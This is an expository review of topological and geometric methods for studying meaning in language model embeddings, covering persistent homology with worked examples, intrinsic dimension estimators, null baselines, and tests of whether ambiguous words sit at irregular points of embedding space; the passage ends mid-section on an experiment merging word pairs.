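# Topological and Geometric Probes of Meaning in Language Model Embeddings

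## What topological features of embeddings are and how they are computed

Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of a set of points: how many separate clumps the points form, whether they surround a hole, and over what range of distances each of these features appears. Researchers can apply it to language models because a model represents a word or a sentence as a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. A vocabulary or a text then becomes a cloud of points with a measurable shape. Researchers hope that this shape is related to meaning. For example, words with several senses may sit in odd places, or two languages may have similar clouds because their speakers talk about the same world.

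The field is small. *Unveiling Topological Structures from Language* (Uchendu and Le, 2024) counts 100 papers on text or speech, the earliest from 2012. Whether any of their results bear on meaning depends on what affects the measurements, and examples small enough to compute by hand show this best.

### Embeddings, hidden states and point clouds

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a stretch of sound. Older models such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) analysed two public releases with 300 numbers per word, one from GloVe with 1.2 million entries and one from Word2Vec with 3 million. Such embeddings are static, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in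 one about loans.

Today's language models also start from a fixed table. They split a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and look up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Hidden states are contextual, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

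A point cloud is a set of these vectors together with a distance between them, and the same model yields very different clouds depending on which vectors the researcher collects. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024) uses one point per word in 300-dimensional space, so its clouds describe vocabularies. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of all the tokens in one question at one layer, which gives at most a few dozen points for a short question. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the hidden state of each prompt's last token, so its cloud has one point for each of 750 prompts. Sentence embedding models similarly give one point per sentence. A loop among words, a loop among the tokens of one question and a loop among prompts are unrelated findings, although the software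 reports them in the same format.

The choice of distance also matters. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, not on their lengths. On samples of 2,000 words, Quigley found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two distances for GloVe and only 0.09 for Word2Vec. For Word2Vec, then, how close two words are by one distance barely predicts how close they are by the other, and a shape computed from one distance may not resemble a shape computed from the other.

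### Persistent homology on a square and a rectangle

By itself, a finite set of points has an uninteresting topology because the points are all separate and there are no holes, as Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) note in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. The field's main tools are persistent homology and Mapper. Persistent homology gradually thickens the cloud of points and records how its topology changes. Mapper draws the cloud as a graph of overlapping clusters.

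To build a Vietoris–Rips complex, we choose a threshold distance and draw an edge between every two points that are no farther apart than the threshold. We then fill in the triangle between any three points that all have edges to one another, the solid tetrahedron between any four, and so on in higher dimensions. As we raise the threshold from zero, separate pieces merge, closed circuits of edges appear, and triangles eventually fill those circuits. The connected pieces are called H0 features, and the loops, meaning circuits that filled triangles do not yet cover, are called H1 features. A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, its death is the threshold at which it vanishes, and its persistence is the difference between the two. Because the method records features across all thresholds, we don't have to decide which single threshold is right.

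*Topological data analysis and clustering* (Panagopoulos, 2022) gives a worked example using the four corners of a unit square. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart, and opposite corners are √2 (about 1.414) apart.

- Below a threshold of 1 there are four separate pieces, all with birth 0.
- At 1 the four sides appear together. Four pieces become one, so three H0 features die at 1 and the last one never dies. The sides also form a closed circuit. No triangle has all three of its edges yet, since the diagonals are missing, and so a loop appears.
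- At √2 the diagonals arrive, triangles fill the square, and the loop dies.

The record is therefore three H0 features at (0, 1), one at (0, ∞), and one H1 feature at (1, √2), with persistence 0.414. A persistence diagram plots each (birth, death) pair as a point, and a barcode draws it as a horizontal bar from birth to death. Researchers usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as noise.

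If we stretch the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 2, only the short sides appear at a threshold of 1. They join the corners into two pairs, which accounts for two H0 deaths. At 2, the long sides join the pairs, causing a third H0 death, and also close a loop. The loop dies when the diagonals appear at √5, about 2.236.

| Points | H0 deaths | Loop birth | Loop death | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
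| Unit square | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 |
| 1 by 2 rectangle | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 2.236 | 0.236 |

The rectangle has the shorter bar even though it encloses twice the area. Persistence is the difference between the distance at which a loop closes and the distance at which it fills in, so a large but sparsely sampled hole can have low persistence.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the death values of H0 equal the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. For the rectangle, those edges are 1, 1 and 2. The tree does not capture loops. Damrich and colleagues note that computing H0 alone amounts to single-linkage clustering, a statistical method that long predates the use of the term "topological" in this literature.

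Published values can differ by a factor of two for the same data because some works record the radius of a ball grown around each point instead of the distance between points. *Linguistics from a topological viewpoint* (2024) uses the radius, so a simplex enters at radius r once all its points lie within 2r of one another. Under this convention, the square's loop runs from 0.5 to 0.707, half the values above.

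### The distance between two diagrams

To compare two clouds, researchers often compute a distance between their diagrams. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (Oudot and Solomon, 2018) defines one such distance, the bottleneck distance, by matching bars from one diagram with bars from the other. The mismatch of a pair is the difference between its births or between its deaths, whichever is larger. Any bar may also be left unpaired, and its mismatch is then half its length, which is its distance from the diagonal of the diagram, where birth equals death. The bottleneck distance is the largest mismatch in the matching that makes this largest mismatch as small as possible.

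The loop of the square is the point (1, 1.414), and the loop of the rectangle is (2, 2.236). Matching them gives a distance of 1, the larger of the differences between their births (1) and their deaths (0.822). Leaving both unmatched gives each a distance of half its lifetime, which is 0.414/2 = 0.207 for the square and 0.236/2 = 0.118 for the rectangle. The larger of these is 0.207, which is less than 1, so the bottleneck distance is about 0.207.

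The distance of 0.207 comes from leaving the square's loop unmatched, so it does not measure how similar the two loops are. The bottleneck distance between two loop diagrams can never exceed half the longest bar in either, because every bar can be left unmatched. Two point clouds whose loops all have short bars will therefore be close to each other whatever those loops are, so a small distance between two embeddings does not by itself show that they agree.

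The Wasserstein distance adds up the matching distances, whereas the bottleneck distance takes only the largest; *Atom-specific persistent homology and its application to protein flexibility analysis* (2019) gives both formulas. For a chosen power p, the Wasserstein distance raises each matching distance to the power p, adds the results over the whole arrangement, takes the p-th root, and uses the arrangement with the smallest total. With p = 1, the two loops above are 0.207 + 0.118 = 0.325 apart. *A Stable Cardinality Distance for Topological Classification* (2018) notes that the Wasserstein distance has no separate penalty for a difference in the number of features; each surplus feature adds only its distance to the diagonal. But a thousand surplus loops of length 0.01 add 5 to the sum when p = 1 and at most 0.005 to the bottleneck distance, so the two measures can give very different results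 for the same pair of clouds.

Diagrams are mathematically appealing because they are stable. If no point of a cloud moves by more than ε, no distance between points changes by more than 2ε. By a theorem that Oudot and Solomon review, the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is then at most 2ε. The converse does not hold, since clouds that have little in common can also have similar diagrams.

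### Intrinsic dimension

Embeddings with 300 coordinates can lie on a shape with fewer than 300 dimensions. The shape's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it. A bent wire in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Intrinsic dimension can be found by counting the neighbours within a radius r of a point. Doubling r doubles the count on a wire, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid block. In d dimensions, the count N(r) grows like r^d, so a plot of log N(r) against log r is a straight line with slope d.

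*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) estimates dimension this way at each token, assuming that tokens spread roughly evenly over whatever space they occupy. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) applies the same idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and finds a slope of about 53 near the token "#". At that slope, doubling the radius would multiply the number of neighbours by 2^53, or about nine quadrillion, but GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens. Even a 1 percent increase in radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 1.7, so the estimate must come from a narrow range of radii. *The structure of the token space* notes that the right range depends delicately on the individual curve.

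Another common estimator, due to Levina and Bickel, fixes the number of neighbours and looks at how their distances bunch up. If r_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(r_k / r_j) ]^(−1),

with the sum over the neighbours nearer than the k-th. In many dimensions most of the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so the k neighbours all sit at nearly the same distance. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms close to 0, and the inverse is large. Averaging over all points gives one figure for the cloud.

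### What a diagram keeps and what it discards

Persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so rotating, reflecting or shifting a point cloud does not change its persistence diagram. This is an advantage when comparing two models, since coordinate 17 in one has no relation to coordinate 17 in the other.

Multiplying every vector by ten makes every birth and death value ten times larger without changing the shape of the cloud. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* that total persistence can therefore rise during training without any change in loop structure. They also divide it by the diameter of the cloud or by the total persistence of H0, because uniform scaling does not affect these ratios.

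Computing a persistence diagram permanently discards much of the information in a point cloud. Consider a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Its H0 features die at 3 and 4, by which point all three corners are connected. The last side appears at 5 and closes a loop, but the filled triangle appears at the same instant, so the loop has no lifetime. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 6 therefore has exactly the same diagram. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) states that three points in general position cannot be recovered from their diagram, and works out which larger clouds can. *Isometry invariant shape recognition of projectively perturbed point clouds by the mergegram* (2021) gives an example of the same loss for points on a line, using the sets {0, 1, 3, 7, 10} and {0, 4, 6, 9, 10}. The gaps are 1, 2, 4, 3 in the first set and 4, 2, 3, 1 in the second, so the H0 diagrams coincide, although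 the first set has two pairs of points at distance 7 and the second has none.

A more serious loss for questions about meaning is that a persistence diagram does not record which word is at which point. Suppose four English words sit at the corners of a 1 by 2 rectangle, in the order king, queen, pear, apple, so that king and queen share one short side and pear and apple share the other. Suppose also that their French translations form a rectangle of the same size, but with each word moved on by one corner: *roi* is at the queen's corner, *reine* at the pear's, *poire* at the apple's and *pomme* at the king's. The short sides of the French rectangle pair *reine* with *poire* and *roi* with *pomme*, so every word has the wrong partner. Yet both clouds have H0 deaths at 1, 1 and 2 and one loop that lasts from 2 to √5, so any distance between their diagrams is zero. All 24 ways of placing the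 four words on the corners give this same diagram, including the nine that leave no word in its proper place.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, describe methods that turn diagrams into features for comparison as "agnostic to sample-wise correspondence", meaning that they ignore which item goes with which. Paired measures use this correspondence when it is known. Two examples are centered kernel alignment and representation topology divergence, and Wang and Hu extend the latter. Its light version takes the smaller of the English and French distances for each pair of words, computes the minimum spanning tree of this merged table, and subtracts that tree's length from the length of the English tree. In the example, the English tree has length 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. In the merged table, each side of the circuit has length 1, because every two neighbouring words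 are close in at least one language, so the tree has length 3. The divergence is therefore 1, whereas correctly placed translations would have given 0.

Such measures require knowing in advance which items in the two collections correspond. Persistence diagrams can be compared without that pairing, so they appeal to researchers who have two collections and no dictionary between them. However, because the comparison doesn't use the pairing, it can't confirm that a particular pairing is correct.

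The diagram of a cloud of static embeddings also doesn't record word order. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text as a control and notes that this leaves the word counts and the covariance of the embeddings unchanged. The shuffled text has the same set of points in a different order, so its diagram is the same. Shuffling does change a cloud of hidden states, because every token gets a new context and the model computes new vectors, but the diagram still doesn't record the order of the tokens.

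### Points, text length and coordinates

The number of points affects nearly all of these measurements. Quigley generated structureless clouds with a spread similar to GloVe's and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. The estimated dimension was 63.8 with 2,000 points but 31.7 with 50, although the source was the same. With only 50 points, the 20 nearest neighbours make up two fifths of the cloud, so the estimate is hardly local. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio, a popular measure of global dimension, is strongly biased in small samples. According to Wang and Hu, representation topology divergence, a topological sum, has no upper limit and can grow with the number of samples.

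The obvious remedy is to draw the same number of points from each cloud. Sun and colleagues use 300. Across 433 configurations, the ranking from these samples correlated at 0.973 with the ranking from 2,000 points and took about a fiftieth of the computing time. Their data were mostly images, so this result suggests, but doesn't establish, that small samples also work for text.

A text of 150 tokens, however, provides only 150 points. *Short-PHD* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines how having so few points affects the persistent homology dimension, a score that other researchers had proposed for telling machine-written from human-written text. The score is computed from H0 by drawing samples of increasing size n from a text's token vectors, building a minimum spanning tree on each sample, and summing the edge lengths, each raised to the power α. The sum grows like n^((d−α)/d), where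 d is the dimension, so d can be estimated from the growth rate. Human-written texts tend to score higher than machine-written ones.

| Texts | Average tokens | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human | 153 | 10.17 | 1.49 |
| Stories, GPT-3.5 | 276 | 8.84 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia, human | 461 | 10.70 | 1.01 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 | 165 | 8.93 | 1.54 |

Scores vary more among the shorter texts. The two sets of short texts, one human-written and one machine-written, each have a standard deviation of about 1.5, and both sets of longer texts have a smaller one. For the stories, the gap between human and machine texts (1.33) is smaller than the spread among the human texts alone. When Wei and colleagues cut texts down to 50 tokens, the human text scored higher than the machine text in roughly 63 to 65 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

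High dimension can make persistence diagrams unreliable because noise accumulates across coordinates. Damrich and colleagues take points on a circle of radius 1 and add random noise with standard deviation 0.25 to every coordinate. In the plane, two noisy copies of the same point are about 0.5 apart and opposite points are about 2 apart, so the hole is easy to see. In 50 dimensions, two copies are about 2.5 apart and opposite points about 3.2. Because all distances are now nearly alike, the true loop is lost among spurious ones in the diagram. Damrich and colleagues recover it by replacing straight-line distance with a distance computed from random walks on the graph of nearest neighbours. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves more generally that diagrams become unreliable when points are few and the noise is high-dimensional.

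Mistral 7B, one of the models that Robinson and colleagues study, has 4,096 coordinates per token, so a prompt of thirty tokens looks much like the case in the proof. The severity of the problem in practice depends on how many directions the noise fills, which cannot be determined from the number of coordinates. Jiang and colleagues reduce the number of coordinates before they compute anything. In any case, a missing loop in a raw embedding is weak evidence that the model represents nothing circular.

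### Null baselines

All these quantities vary with sample size, scale and dimension, so a number such as "intrinsic dimension 26" or "total persistence 11" means little without a null baseline to compare it with. To get this baseline, researchers repeat the measurement on data from which they have removed the effect they are testing for and as little else as possible.

Quigley's main baseline is a cloud of random points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real embedding, so it matches the embedding's spread in every direction but has no clusters, loops or other finer structure. Quigley draws ten such clouds and measures how many standard deviations the real value lies from their mean, with three as the conventional threshold. On 2,000-word samples, the Levina–Bickel estimate of local dimension was 25.9 for GloVe and 27.2 for Word2Vec, against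 60.6 and 71.3 for their baselines. Both differences exceed a hundred standard deviations. However, the random clouds fill all 300 dimensions, so the estimator badly underestimates their dimension. The estimates for the real embeddings are therefore better read as a sign of unusually low local dimension than as a count of directions.

The ratio of Gromov's δ to the diameter of the cloud does not clearly distinguish word embeddings from structureless baselines. Some researchers take a low ratio as a sign that data have a tree-like structure, as a hierarchy of concepts might. With vectors scaled to equal length, the ratio is 0.095 for GloVe and 0.086 for Word2Vec, compared with 0.107 and 0.100 for the baselines, and these differences are within two standard deviations. Quigley, who began with the tree-like reading as a hypothesis, concludes that it needs more support than this statistic.

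Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier on images, some of them falsely labelled. Late in training, the falsely labelled images formed clouds with 1.29 to 1.37 times the total loop persistence of the correctly labelled ones, and a difference remained after correcting for scale. But they detected no difference between the groups when they measured how far each group's persistence exceeded that of Gaussian clouds fitted to its own classes. The higher persistence may therefore reflect only how widely, and in which directions, the points spread.

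A difference from a Gaussian cloud does not show that a structure comes from language. To test whether it does, Quigley trained models on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and again on copies with the words in random order, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. The skip-gram model (Word2Vec's training method) had a local dimension 33.8 below its Gaussian baseline on real text but only 4.6 below on shuffled text, so most of the effect depends on which words occur together. A second statistic, curvature, reflects how far the neighbourhoods of adjacent words overlap. It was well above its baseline on real text, and shuffled text reproduced 91 percent of the excess. However, the shuffled models reached that value differently from the real model, through a few hub words that were neighbours to hundreds of others, so Quigley does not settle what causes the curvature in the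 real model.

*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) conjectures that, after suitable rescaling, bars produced by noise follow the same distribution across very different kinds of data. It uses this conjecture to test whether the bar for an individual loop is longer than chance would produce.

Claims that two embeddings are semantically aligned, so that items with the same meaning sit in corresponding places, need another baseline. This baseline repeats the measurement after pairing each word with a random partner. It is a demanding test for a paired score, but no result based on the distance between two persistence diagrams can pass it, because shuffling the pairs never changes that distance.

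## Word meanings: whether ambiguous words sit at irregular points

"Mole" can mean an animal, a birthmark or a spy, but a static embedding gives the word a single vector. That vector should be close to the vectors for "birthmark" and "counterspy", even though those two should be far from each other. In *Topology of Word Embeddings*, Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argue that this conflict places words with several meanings at irregular points, where smooth sheets of the embedding space meet, and that we can find these points from the vectors alone.

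The claim challenges the manifold hypothesis, the common assumption that real data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates. A manifold looks like a line, a flat disc or a higher-dimensional ball when we zoom in far enough on any point. The surface of a doughnut is a manifold, but a pair of crossing lines is not, because the point where they meet looks like a crossing at any magnification.

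### Where the sheets meet

Suppose every meaning had its own point and these points formed a smooth sheet. The animal sense of "mole" would be near "badger", and the spy sense would be in another part of the sheet, near "agent". English uses one word for both, so we would have to bend the sheet until the two points touch and then glue them together. Jakubowski and colleagues call the result a pinched manifold.

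Removing a point shows whether it is glued or ordinary. A small disc around an ordinary point becomes a single ring when its centre is removed. A glued point is the shared centre of two discs that touch nowhere else, so removing it leaves two separate rings. A word with four meanings would leave four. The sheet needs at least two dimensions for this test, since removing any point from a line cuts it in two. Synonyms don't cause this problem, because putting two words in nearly the same place leaves the shape unchanged.

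Temčinas (2018) suggested in *Local Homology of Word Embeddings* that "bank" might lie where a structure of finance words crosses a structure of river words. Temčinas tried to divide the vocabulary into smooth pieces, but this mostly failed because very few words ended up grouped together. Temčinas found the shape around individual words more informative.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a rival account, in which a static vector is roughly an average of the vectors that the word's senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. The average of two distant points lies between them, so the vector for "mole" would lie between the animal words and the spy words, on neither sheet. Its neighbours could still fall into two groups, one on each side, so finding two groups around a word doesn't show that two sheets meet there.

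### The topological polysemy score

Jakubowski and colleagues turn the idea into a score for each word, in five steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1, because the training of such embeddings concerns only the angles between vectors.
2. Take the word's n nearest neighbours and leave out the word itself. This is the removal of the centre.
3. Shift the cloud so that the word would be at the origin, and move every neighbour to distance 1 from it. Only the neighbours' directions from the word remain. Without this step the score would mostly measure how crowded the region is.
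4. Compute the H0 persistence diagram of these n points.
5. Take the Wasserstein distance between this diagram and an empty one. Every bar goes unmatched, so each contributes half its length.

Fifty neighbours merge in 49 steps, and this score adds up half the distance at which each merge happens, so it doesn't count the groups. If one word's neighbours form two groups, with gaps of 1.0 inside the groups and 1.4 between them, the score is (48 × 1.0 + 1.4)/2 = 24.7. If another word's neighbours form a single group with even gaps of 1.1, the score is 49 × 1.1/2, or about 27.0. The single group scores higher because its neighbours are more spread out.

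Real scores seem to work much the same way. With 50 neighbours, "reap", which has two senses, scores 26.658, and "house", which has 14, scores 28.999. These scores correspond to average gaps of about 1.09 and 1.18. Two perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart, so the neighbours of both words are widely scattered, and the difference in scores could come from a slight difference in scatter.

### Agreement with counts of senses

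Jakubowski and colleagues used the fastText program to train static vectors on 65 million words of text from SemEval-2010, a competition in which programs sorted passages by the meaning of an ambiguous word. Human annotators had determined how many meanings each of the 100 competition words had. A much larger comparison uses sense counts from WordNet, a database of word senses. The table shows how the score correlates with both counts and with word frequency.

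| Neighbours | Meanings in SemEval (100 words) | Senses in WordNet (62,049 words) | Frequency (127,151 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 0.411 | 0.096 | −0.003 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 | −0.006 |
| 60 | 0.414 | 0.076 | −0.008 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 | −0.013 |

The best SemEval correlation, 0.424, accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the number of meanings. It is based on only 100 words, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.57, and uses 50 neighbours, the setting that did best on those same words. For the WordNet words, the same setting accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the drop to their small training text and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between senses. These reasons could explain a weak correlation, but they don't explain why the WordNet correlation is highest at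 ten neighbours, where the SemEval correlation vanishes and which Jakubowski and colleagues consider too few to capture several meanings. The SemEval and WordNet correlations may well reflect different properties of the words.

Word frequency is a rival explanation, since common words tend to have more senses. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) notes that the single-sense words in its English data are much less frequent than the ambiguous ones. But *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020) finds that ranking words by frequency predicts human rankings of ambiguity better than chance but not well. The near-zero correlations in the last column are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the score rises with frequency.

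They don't rule out the others. *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019) finds that in Dutch and Spanish the linear correlation between frequency and number of senses is close to zero, while the rank correlation is clearly positive. A few extremely common words can make a linear correlation miss a relationship. The frequency column also covers the whole vocabulary, which is mostly rare words, so it is weak evidence about the 100 words that produced the 0.424. A correlation computed on those 100 words with frequency held fixed would be more convincing.

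### Sorting passages and counting senses

In the SemEval competition, programs sorted 8,915 passages by the meaning of the target word. Jakubowski and colleagues cluster a word's neighbours, treat each cluster as a meaning, and assign a passage to the cluster it shares the most words with, relative to size. They rank programs by the product of two standard measures of agreement with the human sorting. By this ranking, their method comes second, with 0.0735 against 0.0782 for the best, and beats several more complicated programs.

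That is a good result for such a simple method, but it is weak evidence for pinching. The method doesn't use the topological score, and it should work whenever the neighbours of different senses form groups, with or without pinching. The best setting also uses 5,000 neighbours, about 4 percent of the vocabulary, whereas the hypothesis concerns a word's immediate surroundings. With 500 neighbours, the product falls to 0.0400. Another version, with a different clustering method, used the topological score to set the number of clusters and did slightly better than the best fixed number, 0.0588 against 0.0567.

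Rawson, Dooley and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis for Word Sense Disambiguation*, try to recover the number of senses a word has. They use Word2Vec vectors trained on a text with annotated senses, and count the unusually long H0 bars around each word. The best average error is 19 percent of the true number for words with 10 to 19 senses, and 41 percent for words with 2 to 9 senses.

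Always guessing the same number does about as well. If all counts within each group were equally common, always answering 13 for counts from 10 to 19 would give an average error of 18 percent, and always answering 4 for counts from 2 to 9 would give 42 percent. The best settings also differ between the two groups, at 200 neighbours and 25, so we would need to know the count roughly before choosing one. With a single setting for all the words, the lowest error is 52 percent.

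### Testing the tokens of language models

Jakubowski and colleagues restricted their study to static embeddings because they expected context to weaken the effect. But a language model also begins with a fixed table of token vectors, and Robinson and colleagues test whether the space around each token in that table looks smooth.

The test plots the number of neighbours against the radius on logarithmic scales, where the slope gives the dimension. The null hypothesis is that the slope stays constant up to a radius that depends on how sharply the surface bends. If the slope changes by a statistically significant amount, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

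A second null hypothesis is weaker because it allows the slope to fall. On a long, narrow ribbon, for example, a small disc grows in two dimensions, but once it is wider than the ribbon it can grow only lengthwise, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues call a surface thickened in this way a fibre bundle, and prove that its slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows. A significant rise therefore rejects this hypothesis as well.

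They set the significance threshold at 0.001 and tested four open models. The fourth column below lists each model's vocabulary size divided by 1,000. This is the number of rejections to expect by chance if every neighbourhood were smooth, without correcting for the number of tests.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by accident | Fibre bundle rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
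| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

The caption to the published results says that the p-values account for multiple testing but doesn't name the procedure. If they are uncorrected, most of the rejections could be due to chance, though a few would survive correction. The GPT-2 token "Xan", for example, has a p-value of about 3 in 100 million, and a set of 50,257 smooth tokens would produce one that small only about once in 700 tries. Either way, the rejections cover only about one token in a thousand, so the abstract's phrase "frequently rejected" is strange. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), a companion work with the same lead author, allows for more irregularity. It describes the space at "almost all tokens" as a fibre bundle over a stratified manifold, a shape made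 of smooth pieces that may meet at irregular points.

Robinson and colleagues support the link to ambiguity with examples. They point out that "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and that "aunder" completes "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. However, the GPT-2 tokens for which they reject the fibre bundle hypothesis also include "Malaysian", "Thankfully" and "donor", and they don't compare the share of ambiguous words among these tokens with the share among those that passed. They also say that these rejections are more common at larger radii, which they consider consistent with the polysemy account, but their counts add up to 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

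Llemma and Mistral provide a better check because they have the same vocabulary. If ambiguous words caused the irregularities, the two models should share some irregular tokens. Apart from a few entries listed only as Cyrillic characters, no token is on both lists. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, and they acknowledge that a rejection doesn't identify the kind of irregularity. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) states without this caveat that "the singularities correspond to polysemous words".

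### The consequence for prompts

Robinson and colleagues conclude that if two prompts mean the same and one contains an irregular token, the response to that one will probably be less stable. They derive this from a theorem about when the shape of the token space carries over into a model's output, and did not test it by running prompts. The theorem applies if we collect more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens but no more than w, where w is the length of the context window, d the dimension of a smooth surface containing the tokens, and ℓ the number of coordinates. For Mistral, with w and ℓ both 4,096 and d estimated at 48, 97 tokens are enough. GPT-2 would need 1,038, more than its window of 1,024, although a lower estimate of d reduces this to 38.

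Where the theorem applies, it guarantees for typical transformers that irregular points of the token space remain irregular in the output. The claim about prompts depends on how much the output varies near such a point, which the theorem doesn't establish. The theorem is also compatible with models using context to tell senses apart. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the same ambiguous word in different contexts in three models. It finds that the word's hidden states are most distinct in the middle layers and partly converge again in the late layers, where the models' predictions differ most.

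### A cluster of short vectors

Robinson and colleagues also argue against the manifold hypothesis on the grounds that dimension estimates vary widely between tokens. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at small radii half of GPT-2's tokens have estimates between 20 and 531, with a median of 389. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces most of this spread to unusually short vectors.

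If most token vectors have length ρ and are roughly perpendicular, as vectors in high dimensions tend to be, any two of them are about 1.41ρ apart. A vector close to the origin is only about ρ from all of them. So the nearest neighbours of almost any token are these short vectors, all at nearly the same distance. As the radius passes ρ, the neighbour count rises sharply, and the steep slope looks like a very high dimension.

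Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the shortest tenth of the vectors and ran it again. The median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens above 300 fell from 82 percent to zero. At large radii the median rose only from 46 to 57. With a standard estimator, scaling all vectors to the same length lowered GPT-2's median as much as deleting the short ones did. Across the Pythia family, estimated dimension appeared to grow with model size, from 27 to 122, but without the short vectors it is between 10 and 17 at every size.

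There were 3 formal rejections among the 4,000 tokens before the removal and 2 after. Short vectors do not explain these, but a threshold of 0.001 would produce about four by chance.

Vector length depends partly on token frequency. The shortest vectors tend to belong to common tokens in GPT-2 and to rarer tokens in Pythia. Most of the large differences in dimension between GPT-2's tokens come from these short vectors, and so can be explained without reference to meaning.

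### Coherent neighbourhoods and shared geometry

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measure dimension differently. They take a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and count how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for 95 percent of their variation. In a medium-sized version of GPT-2, tokens with low values have neighbours that obviously belong together:

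| Token | Dimension | Some of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| *random vector* | 605 | ranch, Station, onial |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, theless |
| oit | 635 | mathemat, yip, theless |

Lee and colleagues judged the coherence of these groups by eye, and they leave open what determines a token's dimension. The highest values belong to word fragments such as "oit", "ussed" and "acial", which suggests that how the tokeniser splits words matters more than ambiguity. Robinson and colleagues similarly report that Pythia's irregular tokens are nearly all fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own, while GPT-2's are tokens that can only begin a word. Neither team compares ambiguous and unambiguous tokens of the same type, so tokenisation could explain both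 sets of results. Jakubowski and colleagues avoid fragments by using whole words, but fastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters, so words with similar spellings can become neighbours.

The evidence is stronger that models in the same family share much of this geometry. Lee and colleagues write each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and for most tokens the weights are very similar between models. The dimensions of 500 sampled tokens also correlate strongly within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but only weakly within Gemma 2.

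This shared geometry has a practical use. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the output token tables of two Llama 3 models and used it to transfer steering vectors from the smaller model to the larger. In most cases the transferred vectors had much the same effect as the larger model's own, so the geometry is not just noise. But the models in a family share a tokeniser and probably much of their training text, so they would also share any irregularities caused by fragments or by frequency.

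### Merging two words on purpose

Giving a word a second meaning is the most direct way to test whether the added meaning changes the word's surroundings. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) merged pairs of unrelated words into single invented words in a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories. For example, "marmalade" and "structure" both became "structalade". They also merged pairs of similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya". They then measured the average distance between each word and its 20 nearest neighbours in a Word2Vec embedding.

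| Type of word | Recipes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One sense | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Several related senses | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Two similar words merged | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Two unrelated words merged | 0.36 | 0.40 |

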